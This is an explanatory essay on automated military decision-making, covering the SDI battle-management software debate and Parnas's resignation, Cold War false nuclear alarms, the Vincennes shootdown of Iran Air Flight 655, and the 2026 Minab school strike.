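| How much unproven risk is acceptable? | Moral | Estimates of the risk, followed by a political choice |
| Who should answer for a machine's mistake? | Moral and legal | A rule that people regard as fair and that encourages care |
| Should a person make some decisions even if a machine would make them better? | Moral | No experiment |

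The participants often mixed up technical and political questions. Karp's question about whether the software would be reliable enough was only partly technical. Programmers can estimate how often software might fail, but they have no special authority on how many failures a country should accept. McCarthy was right to object when critics claimed the authority of computer science for their whole conclusion, though his own preference for going ahead was no more scientific.

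Both sides also appealed to professional duty, so that appeal did not settle the dispute. At an artificial intelligence conference in Karlsruhe in 1983, peace campaigners protested against a company they linked to Pershing missiles. Bernard Meltzer wrote in AI Magazine's *Letters to the Editor* that one distinguished scholar told the meeting that supporters of Western arms policy were being fully socially responsible if they believed disarmament would destroy their countries. Meltzer thought the argument frivolous, since almost anyone can sincerely believe that his country is in danger.

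*Computing, research, and war*, an article by university teachers in California, took a more moderate view. They wrote that responsible computer scientists could accept military money but should openly discuss what their work was for. The teachers had started an undergraduate course on the subject in 1987 that included battle management. One student said they would now have to think seriously about "what I am willing and not willing to do".

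## Missile defence and decisions too fast for people

Most of these arguments assumed that an officer would have at least a minute or two to consider a computer's recommendation, but in missile defence he might have less. In the speech that led to SDI, President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". That goal required battle management software that could recognise an attack, separate warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check for hits.

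### The first three minutes of an attack

In 1985 the Pentagon's SDI office appointed a panel, made up mostly of computer scientists, to study this software. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the panel's report, described three phases of a missile's flight in which a defence could attack:

| Phase | What happens | Length for an intercontinental missile |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | The engines burn, which makes the missile easy to detect | Several minutes |
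| Midcourse | About ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, coast separately through space | 20 to 30 minutes |
| Terminal | The warheads re-enter the atmosphere, which slows light decoys more than heavy warheads | As little as 40 seconds |

The boost phase was the best time to attack, because a single hit removed about ten warheads and any decoys. If 1,000 missiles survived this phase, the later defences would face about 10,000 warheads.

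Missile defence also left people very little time. Donald Latham, the Pentagon's senior official for command and control, told a symposium in April 1984 that a defence against rising missiles had to start "within two to three minutes after the boosters leave the ground". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I* (1984), he expected the defence to be "almost automatic", with thousands of objects in the air at once. The timeline below uses Latham's limit, but its other times are invented.

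| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The missiles leave their silos |
| 40 seconds | They rise above the clouds, and a satellite detects their exhaust |
| 70 seconds | Computers have tracked them long enough to estimate where they are going |
| 80 seconds | A warning appears on an officer's screen |
| 120 to 180 seconds | Latham's limit for starting the defence |

The officer has between 40 and 100 seconds to read the warning, rule out a satellite launch or a faulty sensor, reach somebody with the authority to fire, and pass on the answer. A president woken by a telephone call might need all of that time to understand the question.

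Waiting longer would leave fewer interceptors within range. Suppose the missiles burn for five minutes and the orbiting interceptors travel at an average of 5 kilometres a second. An interceptor that starts two minutes after launch has three minutes left and can reach a missile 900 kilometres away. One that starts a minute later can reach only 600 kilometres. The area within reach depends on the square of the distance, so the extra minute puts 56 per cent of the interceptors that could have reached the missile out of range. The Soviet Union could also build missiles that burned faster, as the Eastport group expected. If a missile burned out in 100 seconds, even a decision at two minutes would come too late.

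People could still make decisions before and after the boost phase. A president could switch the system on during a crisis, officers could stand it down after a false alarm, and the midcourse phase allowed time to intervene. But once switched on, the boost defence would attack without anyone approving each attack, which is delegation in the strict sense. Latham's outline of the system is consistent with this. The part that fought the midcourse battle would receive "launch and engagement authority", but the magazine's summary lists no such step for the boost phase.

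In its 1983 plan, DARPA thought it likely that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems" for defence against nuclear missiles. It went on to warn that the factors affecting decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. DARPA had also argued that existing computers coped badly with the unexpected, so missile defence was both the task that most needed automation and the hardest to automate.

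At a Senate hearing in April 1984, senators pressed officials about letting computers decide when to fire. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, testified with George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI. Cooper suggested that technology might prevent a president from making a mistake. Newspapers reported that when the officials acknowledged that a computer might have to make the decision, Senator Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president he was out of the decision-making process. Keyworth said that he certainly had not. A president could decide in advance when to switch the system on, but he would then be approving a procedure rather than a response to a particular attack.

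### Why Parnas resigned

David Parnas resigned from the computing panel on 28 June 1985, before it had finished its work, and sent the SDI office eight short essays explaining why. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped to develop software for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft and did not object to weapons development in general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, he was the first scientist known to have quit after the SDI office hired him.

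Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody could ever be confident the system would work, which is a narrower claim than saying it would fail. He based his argument on the conditions under which the software would have to operate.

One problem was that programmers could not know the requirements in advance. Software that recognises a target relies on assumptions about its characteristics, some of which an enemy could change on the day of battle. For example, a program might distinguish warheads from balloon decoys by temperature, because a heavy warhead cools more slowly than a thin balloon. If the Soviets put a small heater in each balloon, the program would mistake the balloons for warheads and shoot at them, even though it was working as written.

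Programmers also could not know which of their own computers, sensors and radio links would survive. Parnas had seen software cope with broken equipment only when the likely failures were known from experience, failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. A nuclear attack would meet none of these conditions. An explosion in space might disable several satellites at once, just when the remaining ones had the most missiles to track.

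Realistic testing was also impossible. Parnas wrote that nobody had installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions. Even a minor change to military aircraft software required ground tests and then flight tests, and faults still appeared in combat. Latham had acknowledged the same difficulty a year earlier, when he said that testing one interceptor against one missile would be "meaningless" and asked how anyone could test many interceptors against many missiles.

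Finally, programmers would have no time to make repairs during the battle. Parnas pointed out that the armed services flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and that soldiers in Vietnam had left notes about faults on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. He thought software became reliable only through this kind of correction in use. The Pacific Fleet's staff could report a wrong answer from FRESH and receive a new version within three months, but a missile attack would be over before anyone found the fault.

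Parnas also distrusted expert systems as a remedy, because their developers kept adding rules for cases that the old rules had missed, until nobody could predict what the program would do. The developers also relied on interviews with experts. A locomotive specialist could explain how he found a fault, but Parnas doubted that SDI could find anyone who could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

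The other remedy, which McCarthy favoured for parts of the system, was to prove mathematically that a program met its specification. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, whereas the official estimate for missile defence was millions of instructions. Even a program proved to meet its specification would fail to detect the heated balloons if the specification assumed that balloons were cold.

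Some of Parnas's colleagues on the panel told the Los Angeles Times that he had acted too hastily, because the panel's job was to identify problems and try to solve them. He had reached his conclusions after attending only the first meeting. But he based his premises on the nature of a nuclear attack, which further meetings could not have changed.

Parnas's argument is more open to challenge on what the defence was for. He took Reagan's goal literally and asked whether Americans could rely on the system to remove the nuclear threat. The Eastport group did not expect an early system to be nearly perfect, but thought it could still help by making Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. If they thought the software had an even chance of working, they might hesitate to attack, but Americans could hardly rely on those odds to remove the threat.

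### The Eastport group's loosely coordinated defence

In its December 1985 report, the Eastport Study Group thanked Parnas and agreed with him that the software would contain errors, that nobody could test the whole system short of a war, and that neither artificial intelligence nor mathematical proof would be enough by itself. The group still concluded that engineers could develop the software technology within several years if they designed the rest of the system to keep the software simple.

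According to the Eastport group, the companies working on SDI had chosen sensors and weapons first, and treated battle management as something they could add later for less than 5 per cent of the total cost. They had also relied heavily on an earlier official study, the Fletcher report, which described an ideal system with a central file of every object in flight. The group thought a single error in such a system could do too much damage.

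The report proposed organising the orbiting weapons into "battle groups" that used mostly local information. When choosing targets, the weapons would use information from other groups only if it was available. Sensors observing the same missile from different angles would still have to work closely together, and the highest commanders would keep central authority. The report argued that a missile defence could lose track of one missile and still fight the others, unlike a bank, whose records become wrong if it loses one small transaction.

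The geography of the boost phase suited this plan. A weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface, so only about that share of the orbiting weapons could reach missiles launched from a single site. With 400 platforms in orbit, about ten would be in range, and they would need little information from the other 390.

Loose coordination was also meant to make testing easier. The group pointed out that nobody had tested the whole American nuclear force either. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can expect about 80 per cent of those missiles to work in a war, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. Engineers could assess small parts of a loosely coordinated defence in the same way. They could also run the real software through many simulated attacks and keep feeding simulated data to the weapons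 in orbit.

The disadvantage is that two weapons may fire at the same missile while another gets through. The group found that close coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent in some cases, and considered this a small price for simpler software. A rough calculation shows what such a loss could mean. Suppose 200 interceptors face 100 missiles, and each has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the missile it attacks. With perfect coordination, two go after each missile, and 96 missiles are destroyed on average. If every interceptor chooses at random, the expected number is

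100 × (1 − (1 − 0.8/100)²⁰⁰) ≈ 80

Coordination therefore gives 20 per cent more hits, in line with the group's figure. But without coordination, 20 missiles get through instead of 4. At ten warheads each, the later defences would face 200 warheads instead of 40. Doubling the number of interceptors to 400 would bring the number of hits back to 96, so the simpler software would need 200 more interceptors to match the coordinated defence. A defence meant only to create doubt in Moscow could accept the extra 160 warheads more easily than one meant to make missiles obsolete.

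A more serious weakness is that the comparison with offensive missiles assumes that failures are independent. A faulty valve affects one interceptor, but a heated balloon that fooled one interceptor would fool all the others running the same program. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, a newspaper report on a Senate subcommittee hearing, says that Parnas applied his criticisms to decentralised designs as well as centralised ones. Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, and Danny Cohen, the Eastport group's chairman, vigorously disputed his arguments. Having different teams write the programs for different battle groups would make a shared error less likely, but every team would still have to guess what Soviet decoys were like.

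### The debate at MIT

Cohen and Parnas also debated publicly at MIT in the autumn of 1985. Jacky, who attended, notes that the national press covered the debate. CPSR's Boston chapter made a video of it, and Bowyer summarises each speaker's arguments in *Video Review*.

Michael Dertouzos, who introduced the debate, described SDI as using a "consistent, distributed database", meaning that its copies would all agree. The Eastport group thought a missile defence did not need this, so the two sides were partly judging different systems. Charles Seitz, a member of the group, said feasibility depended heavily on the choice of design, and he outlined a hierarchical one.

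Parnas said it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed", and that SDI would leave the United States weaker. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had criticised battle management more generally, argued that nobody could write software for a system whose specifications were unknowable in advance. This is too strong as a general rule, because programmers often start with vague requirements and learn the real ones when people use the program. The argument is more convincing alongside Parnas's points about testing and repair, because the first real use of SDI's software would have been in a nuclear war.

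Cohen suggested that the software's size might become an asset. He may have been thinking of redundancy, since a defence with 100 battle groups could lose ten and still have 90. Redundancy helps when groups fail independently, but it doesn't protect against an error they all share.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from the warning system that SDI would have extended. On 9 November 1979 a training tape fed a simulated Soviet attack into the computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* reports that ten interceptors took off and the crews of about 1,000 missile silos went on alert. According to Kimball (2019), the "doomsday plane", an airborne command post for nuclear war, also took off.

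As PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains, officers cancelled the alert because neither the launch-detection satellites nor the radars showed any sign of an attack. But the radars could detect intercontinental missile warheads only after they had risen above the horizon, which takes longer than the two or three minutes Latham allowed. A boost defence would therefore have had to rely on satellite data that the radars could not yet confirm.

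The next major alarm came at 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* reports that the display changed again eighteen seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, NORAD's staff recreated the conditions to find the faulty chip, and similar false messages went out.

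During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that a Soviet attack was under way. Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned that it was a mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, which introduces declassified records of the alarms, dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 1980. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* quotes Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, who complained of a disturbing "complacency" about false alerts.

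A Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences to assess possible missile warnings between January 1979 and the end of June 1980, or nearly seven a day. Latham estimated that the United States had to observe and assess about 500 missile launches a year. At that rate, an automatic defence that mistook only one launch in 1,000 for an attack would start a battle every two years on average.

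Programmers could reduce this risk by requiring the computer to detect, say, 20 launches at once before it fired. Such a rule would prevent most mistakes about single rockets, though it would also let a small attack through. It would not have helped in November 1979, because the false data showed a large attack.

The Eastport group argued that a purely defensive force might need less human control than offensive missiles, and noted that none of the proposed space weapons could damage anything on the ground. An interceptor fired by mistake would not destroy a city, but it might destroy a rocket carrying cosmonauts or, during a crisis, convince Soviet leaders that the United States was clearing the way for its own attack.

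### Johnson's case against launch on warning

Clifford Johnson filed a lawsuit against "launch on warning", the firing of nuclear missiles before anyone has confirmed an attack. His case concerned offensive weapons, where a mistake would be far worse than with defensive ones. The district court dismissed his complaint, and he appealed.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), a transcript of the hearing on 10 July, shows that Johnson objected to launching on a warning for two reasons. The first was Congress's power to declare war. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that the policy would also hand the president's own judgement as commander in chief to a computer. She said Congress could remove the first objection by approving the policy, but not the second.

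One judge restated the argument more clearly than either lawyer, saying that if a computer determined whether to strike, the decision to install the system would be the decision to go to war, because nobody would make another one later. The same reasoning applies to SDI's boost-phase defence, but Brisson agreed that anti-missile weapons were outside the case.

John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether a court should rule on launch on warning, not whether the policy was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision". He argued that the Constitution left military and diplomatic affairs to the president and Congress, and that Congress had approved any such capability by funding it. He warned that a missile from a submarine near Washington might arrive in three minutes, or perhaps in 90 seconds by the following year. A judge suggested that the ability to respond quickly would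 deter an enemy from attacking.

Brisson had difficulty with the facts. When a judge asked whether the capability existed, she said that it did, then that the government had "openly threatened" it. She later agreed that the government had not put it into operation, but then said that the complaint ultimately alleged that it had.

The appeals court rejected the suit in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the district judge had called the matter a political issue that courts were not competent to decide. The appeals judges instead ruled that Johnson had no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy. They did not settle whether such a policy would be lawful. But nuclear procedures were secret, and Penrose had defended the value of keeping enemies uncertain about American intentions, so a private citizen had little prospect of producing such evidence.

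### Golden Dome and Parnas's premises in 2026

By 1990, Congress had given SDI $20.2 billion over seven years, according to Time. Critics in both parties had become disillusioned with the Pentagon's drive to put some version of the system into space. SDI's planners had by then turned to Brilliant Pebbles, a design for many small orbiting interceptors that would each work largely alone. This design took the Eastport group's preference for loose coordination much further.

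The Clinton administration cancelled Brilliant Pebbles. Henry Cooper, a later director of SDI, and William Graham, Reagan's science adviser, maintain that politics rather than technology held the project back (Cooper and Graham, 2025). They may be right about why it was cancelled, but the cancellation also meant that nobody found out whether the software would have worked against a large attack.

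President Trump revived the idea in January 2025 with an order for a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit to attack missiles during the boost phase. In April 2026 Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee, in an *Opening Statement (As Prepared)*, called it impossible to defend the whole country against every kind of threat, and were still asking for a debate on "what exactly is envisioned for Golden Dome". Without a clear public design, outsiders cannot say how far its command software has come or how well it would work. They can still compare Parnas's premises with the task that any such defence would face:

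| Parnas's premise | How far it applies in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Programmers cannot know the targets in advance | Fully, since an enemy can change its missiles and decoys after the software is finished |
| Programmers cannot know which equipment will survive | Fully, against an enemy able to attack satellites and jam radio links |
| Nobody can test the system realistically | To a large nuclear attack. Recent wars have tested regional defences against smaller attacks |
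| Nobody can repair the software during the battle | To a single large attack. Between repeated smaller raids, programmers may have hours or days |
| Nobody has experience with similar systems | To interceptors in orbit, but much less to defences on the ground and at sea |

Parnas's account has aged most on the subject of proof. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. That was more than 17 times the length of the programs Parnas had in mind, and the tools have improved a great deal since. These tools make it more likely that a program meets its specification, but they cannot supply a correct specification of a decoy that an enemy has kept secret.

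Computers are also much faster than in 1984, when Latham said SDI needed processors that could carry out 100 million instructions a second in space. Faster processing gives the officer only a little more time to decide. If better satellites and computers put the warning on his screen 30 seconds after launch instead of 80, he would have between 90 and 150 seconds, provided the enemy's missiles burned no faster than before.

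## Aegis and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

While scientists argued about missile defence in space, the Navy already had a smaller version at sea, called Aegis. It connects a cruiser's radar, computers and missiles so that one crew can fight many aircraft and missiles at once. It entered service in 1983 aboard the *Ticonderoga*. On 3 July 1988 another Aegis cruiser, the *Vincennes*, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the radar data and many of the operators' button presses, so investigators could check the crew's memories against these records.

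### Three minutes to stop a missile

CNAS, a Washington research institute, traces the Navy's interest in automatic air defence to the Japanese kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 (CNAS 2021). Phillips's 1981 article *Battle Group Operations* described the kamikaze aircraft as a guided missile with a young man as its guidance system. Later missiles needed no pilot and flew much faster.

Phillips gives the example of a missile fired at a carrier group from 100 nautical miles away at three times the speed of sound, which would arrive in about three minutes. In that time the defenders have to detect, track and identify it, choose a ship to attack it, launch an interceptor, guide the interceptor to the target, and check the result in time to fire another if it missed. They might have to run several dozen of these sequences at once. If 24 missiles arrived in the same three minutes, an officer who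 approved every shot would have seven and a half seconds for each.

Older ships could not work at that pace. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) describes how operators often turned down the sensitivity of the Navy's main air-defence radar to stop weather and land from appearing as false targets, but this also hid some real targets. In exercises, friendly forces still frequently "engaged" each other.

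The Aegis radar steers its beams electronically, so it can search, track and guide missiles at the same time. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) gives its capacity as more than 100 targets. The computer assigns each target a track number, keeps its position, course, speed and altitude up to date, ranks the threats and matches them with weapons.

### Who fires in each mode

*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for ships' combat system manuals, distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation. In simplified form, these compare with the steps of delegation as follows:

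| Mode | What happens | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The computer supplies tracks and calculations, and operators direct the attack | Display or recommend |
| Semiautomatic | The computer selects a target and weapon and prepares the shot, and a person approves it | Send it after approval |
| Automatic | The computer fires at any target that meets preset criteria, unless somebody stops it | Act unless vetoed, or act alone |

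The preset criteria are part of what the Navy calls "doctrine", rules that officers enter in advance. Some rules only attach a label or sound an alert. One such rule on the *Vincennes* labelled unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The airliner never exceeded 13,500 feet or about 385 knots.

The ship's records contradict Artificial Weapons' online database entry *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, which calls the automatic mode "Auto Special" and presents the airliner as a victim of an autonomous weapon. The ship's standing orders allowed only the captain and the tactical action officer to release weapons, and the captain turned the firing key. Before the launch, the air warfare coordinator repeatedly pressed "assign" or "engage" when he needed to select a weapon, a manual step that would have been unnecessary if the ship had been firing by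 itself.

### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

American warships had been escorting Kuwaiti tankers since 1987 because Iran and Iraq were attacking each other's shipping. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* by mistake and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend.

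Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The confrontation began at about 7:00 a.m. Iranian time, when the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* saw armed Iranian boats approaching a merchant ship. The *Vincennes* went to investigate. At 9:45 its helicopter reported that some of the boats had fired at it, and at 10:13 both American ships opened fire on them. A less censored copy of the report adds that the *Vincennes* entered Iran's territorial waters during the fight, a detail redacted from the version released in 1988.

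Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17, 27 minutes late. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Time | The aircraft in the ship's computer records | Aboard the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, sending a civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
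| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew begins radio warnings |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14. One of the ship's guns jams |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers decides not to fire yet |
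| 10:23 | 16 miles, then 14, climbing from 11,230 to 12,000 feet | A petty officer starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | Just under 12 miles, above 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |

The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet. The airliner had climbed steadily since take-off and stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, a little over three miles from the centre.

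The Americans broadcast nine warnings. Five used a military distress frequency that an airliner would not normally monitor. The other four, including one from the frigate *Sides*, used the civilian distress frequency. These four described the aircraft by details such as its course, speed or position, so a pilot had to work out that they were meant for him. The investigators thought Flight 655's crew were probably not listening to the civilian frequency because they were busy climbing and talking to two control centres.

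Fogarty recommended that future warnings include the aircraft's transponder code. Pilots know this code because they set it themselves, and the *Vincennes* had the airliner's code on record throughout. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, rejected the proposed wording because he considered the existing warning adequate.

### A military code from another aircraft

The ship held conflicting information about the aircraft's identity and altitude:

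| | Identity | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by the main computer | Civilian code 6760 and no military code | Rising throughout |
| Shown to the crew | A military code on a separate device, and an "F-14" tag that an operator added to a large screen | A number on small console readouts, but nothing on the large screens |
| Believed by key members of the crew | An Iranian F-14 | Falling as it approached |

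Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. Flight 655 sent a type of code that any aircraft can use, but the supervisor reported a type used only by military aircraft. He saw it on a device that displayed replies from a selected area. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device did not track it automatically, so it remained set to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the code, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried its signal to the ship.

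The code on the device was probably genuine but came from an aircraft other than the airliner. It matched one that Iranian F-14s had used, and the main computer never linked it to the airliner. The supervisor had also looked for Flight 655 in the schedule, but its scheduled departure time had already passed.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not think this mistake was critical. He argued that an attacker could send a civilian code or none at all, and that without the F-14 report the aircraft would still have been an "assumed enemy". But that label came from a standing instruction that applied to every aircraft flying out of Iran, regardless of what was known about it. Crist ordered the instruction corrected.

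Identifying the aircraft specifically as an F-14 seemed to settle the matter. When one officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the identification did not change.

### Why the crew reported a descent

The four large screens in the ship's command centre showed where aircraft were and how fast they were moving, but could not show altitude as it changed. An operator had to select an aircraft and read its altitude at his own console. To learn whether it was climbing, he had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two.

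The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who was sure that the aircraft was an F-14. He announced over the ship's internal circuit, eventually shouting, that it was losing 1,000 feet per mile, although his own console would have shown it climbing.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the difference. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one story unconsciously changes new information to fit it. The investigators also thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes.

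The coordinator reported that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate someone would get by mistaking ranges of 12, 11 and 10 miles for altitudes in thousands of feet. He also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, although its recorded altitude was 12,950 feet. This does not prove that he confused range with altitude, but such a mistake would explain the rate he reported, which stress alone does not.

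Several others remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The investigators matched one such memory to the altitude recorded for the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck. One operator told them, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind."

A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but the *Sides* reported it as 4131, and the *Vincennes* adopted that number. A British destroyer then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft that was more than 100 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Anyone who entered the old number now got this aircraft instead of the airliner, and one operator selected it for five seconds. After the shooting, the *Vincennes* reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although its computer had recorded about 380. The similarity between 445 and 448 may be a coincidence, and the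 investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks in the data link itself. But Lee and colleagues explain that ships' estimates of their own positions often conflicted in the 1980s, and that their data links sometimes produced several tracks for one aircraft.

### What Rogers knew when he fired

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate threat. The ship, moving at 30 knots, turned so sharply to keep its working gun pointed at them that books and equipment fell off the consoles.

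Rogers relied on an air warfare adviser beside him. The adviser, a highly qualified officer, passed on reports that the aircraft was descending but did not look at the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them", he said of the men who reported the descent. Rogers did not normally check such details on his own console either, because he thought the operators were better trained to do it.

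The captain of the *Vincennes* showed some restraint. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Waiting longer also carried a risk if the aircraft was an F-14. When the ship fired, an F-14 would have needed about another 75 seconds to come within two miles, the range at which it could drop bombs. But the Navy believed that it might carry Maverick missiles, with a range of up to 13 miles, and the *Vincennes*'s own missiles were less likely to hit a target inside 10 miles.

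### The Navy's findings

The first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's early statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had wrongly said that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour.

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that nobody in the Navy had been negligent, and that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly near a battle. Crowe went further and held Iran mainly responsible. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air warfare adviser, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

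Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist's view fits better with the rest of the inquiry, which called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile. Rogers had also held his fire until the reports of a descent began, and he turned the key within about 30 seconds of the first one.

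The Navy judged that Aegis had worked as designed. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the operators had been blamed. But the design included screens that did not show altitude and an identification device that did not follow an aircraft as it moved. Fogarty asked the Navy to look at fixing both. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci also promised psychological testing for Aegis operators.

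### Stress, displays or the captain

The crew of the *Sides*, eighteen miles away, also tracked the airliner, saw it climbing and recorded a civilian code. Two of its sailors thought it was a pilgrimage flight, and the captain, David Carlson, decided that it was not a threat. But the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying straight at it. A crew could therefore read the situation correctly from similar data, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference between the ships was due to stress and how much to judgement.

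Stress probably helps to explain why nobody checked the altitude, but nobody measured the crew's stress, and the medical team arrived after the formal hearings had closed. A 1992 thesis published by The Black Vault focuses instead on organisation and context. The inquiry contains good evidence for this approach. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and made that officer responsible for radio reports to headquarters. This left a less experienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check.

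Other critics have concentrated on Rogers. Carlson wrote in the naval magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that the *Vincennes* had seemed consistently aggressive in the month before the shooting, and that an officer on the *Sides* had jokingly called it "Robo Cruiser". In 1992 *Newsweek* accused the Navy of concealing that the ship had been in Iranian waters, and the less censored report later confirmed that it had entered them. This criticism concerns why the *Vincennes* was in a gunfight beneath a civilian air route, but does not explain why the crew thought a climbing aircraft was descending. The displays and the unchecked reports explain that error better.

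Rogers decided to fire on the basis of crew reports that contradicted the computer. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's information, he "might not have engaged". Critics of battle management had predicted that hurried officers would defer to machines, but too much trust in the computer is the weakest explanation for this decision.

The admiral in command at headquarters could not check the *Vincennes*'s report because he had no usable live data link. He agreed to the attack partly because he trusted Rogers and Aegis, although the crew, not the computer, had made the identification he accepted.

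### The Navy's experiment with better displays

After the shootdown, the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The programme produced a prototype display that plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance, so that a climb or descent was visible at a glance. The display also listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing.

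In 1996 Richard Kelly, Jeffrey Morrison and Susan Hutchins reported a test with 16 experienced officers. The officers worked in eight pairs, one as captain and the other as tactical action officer, and handled simulated air-defence problems with and without the new display. With the display, the pairs needed significantly less discussion to clarify the situation, identified more of the important aircraft early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

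Comparing each pair with itself was sensible, because some officers are better than others. But eight pairs are a small sample, and a simulation cannot reproduce the fear of being hit. Taking more defensive actions is an improvement only if the officers have identified the threats correctly. The earlier identification is the most relevant result for Flight 655, because Rogers's crew had settled on the wrong answer within about three minutes of take-off.

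### The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told reporters that outdated intelligence, hurried planning and heavy reliance on artificial intelligence had contributed. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the system used to record them was not connected to the main targeting database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that some staff had expected Maven, a targeting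 system made by the company Palantir, to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack. An officer on the *Vincennes* could have found the correct altitude on his console, but by these accounts anyone who checked the main database for Minab would have found the same error. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, so the press accounts still rely largely on unnamed officials.
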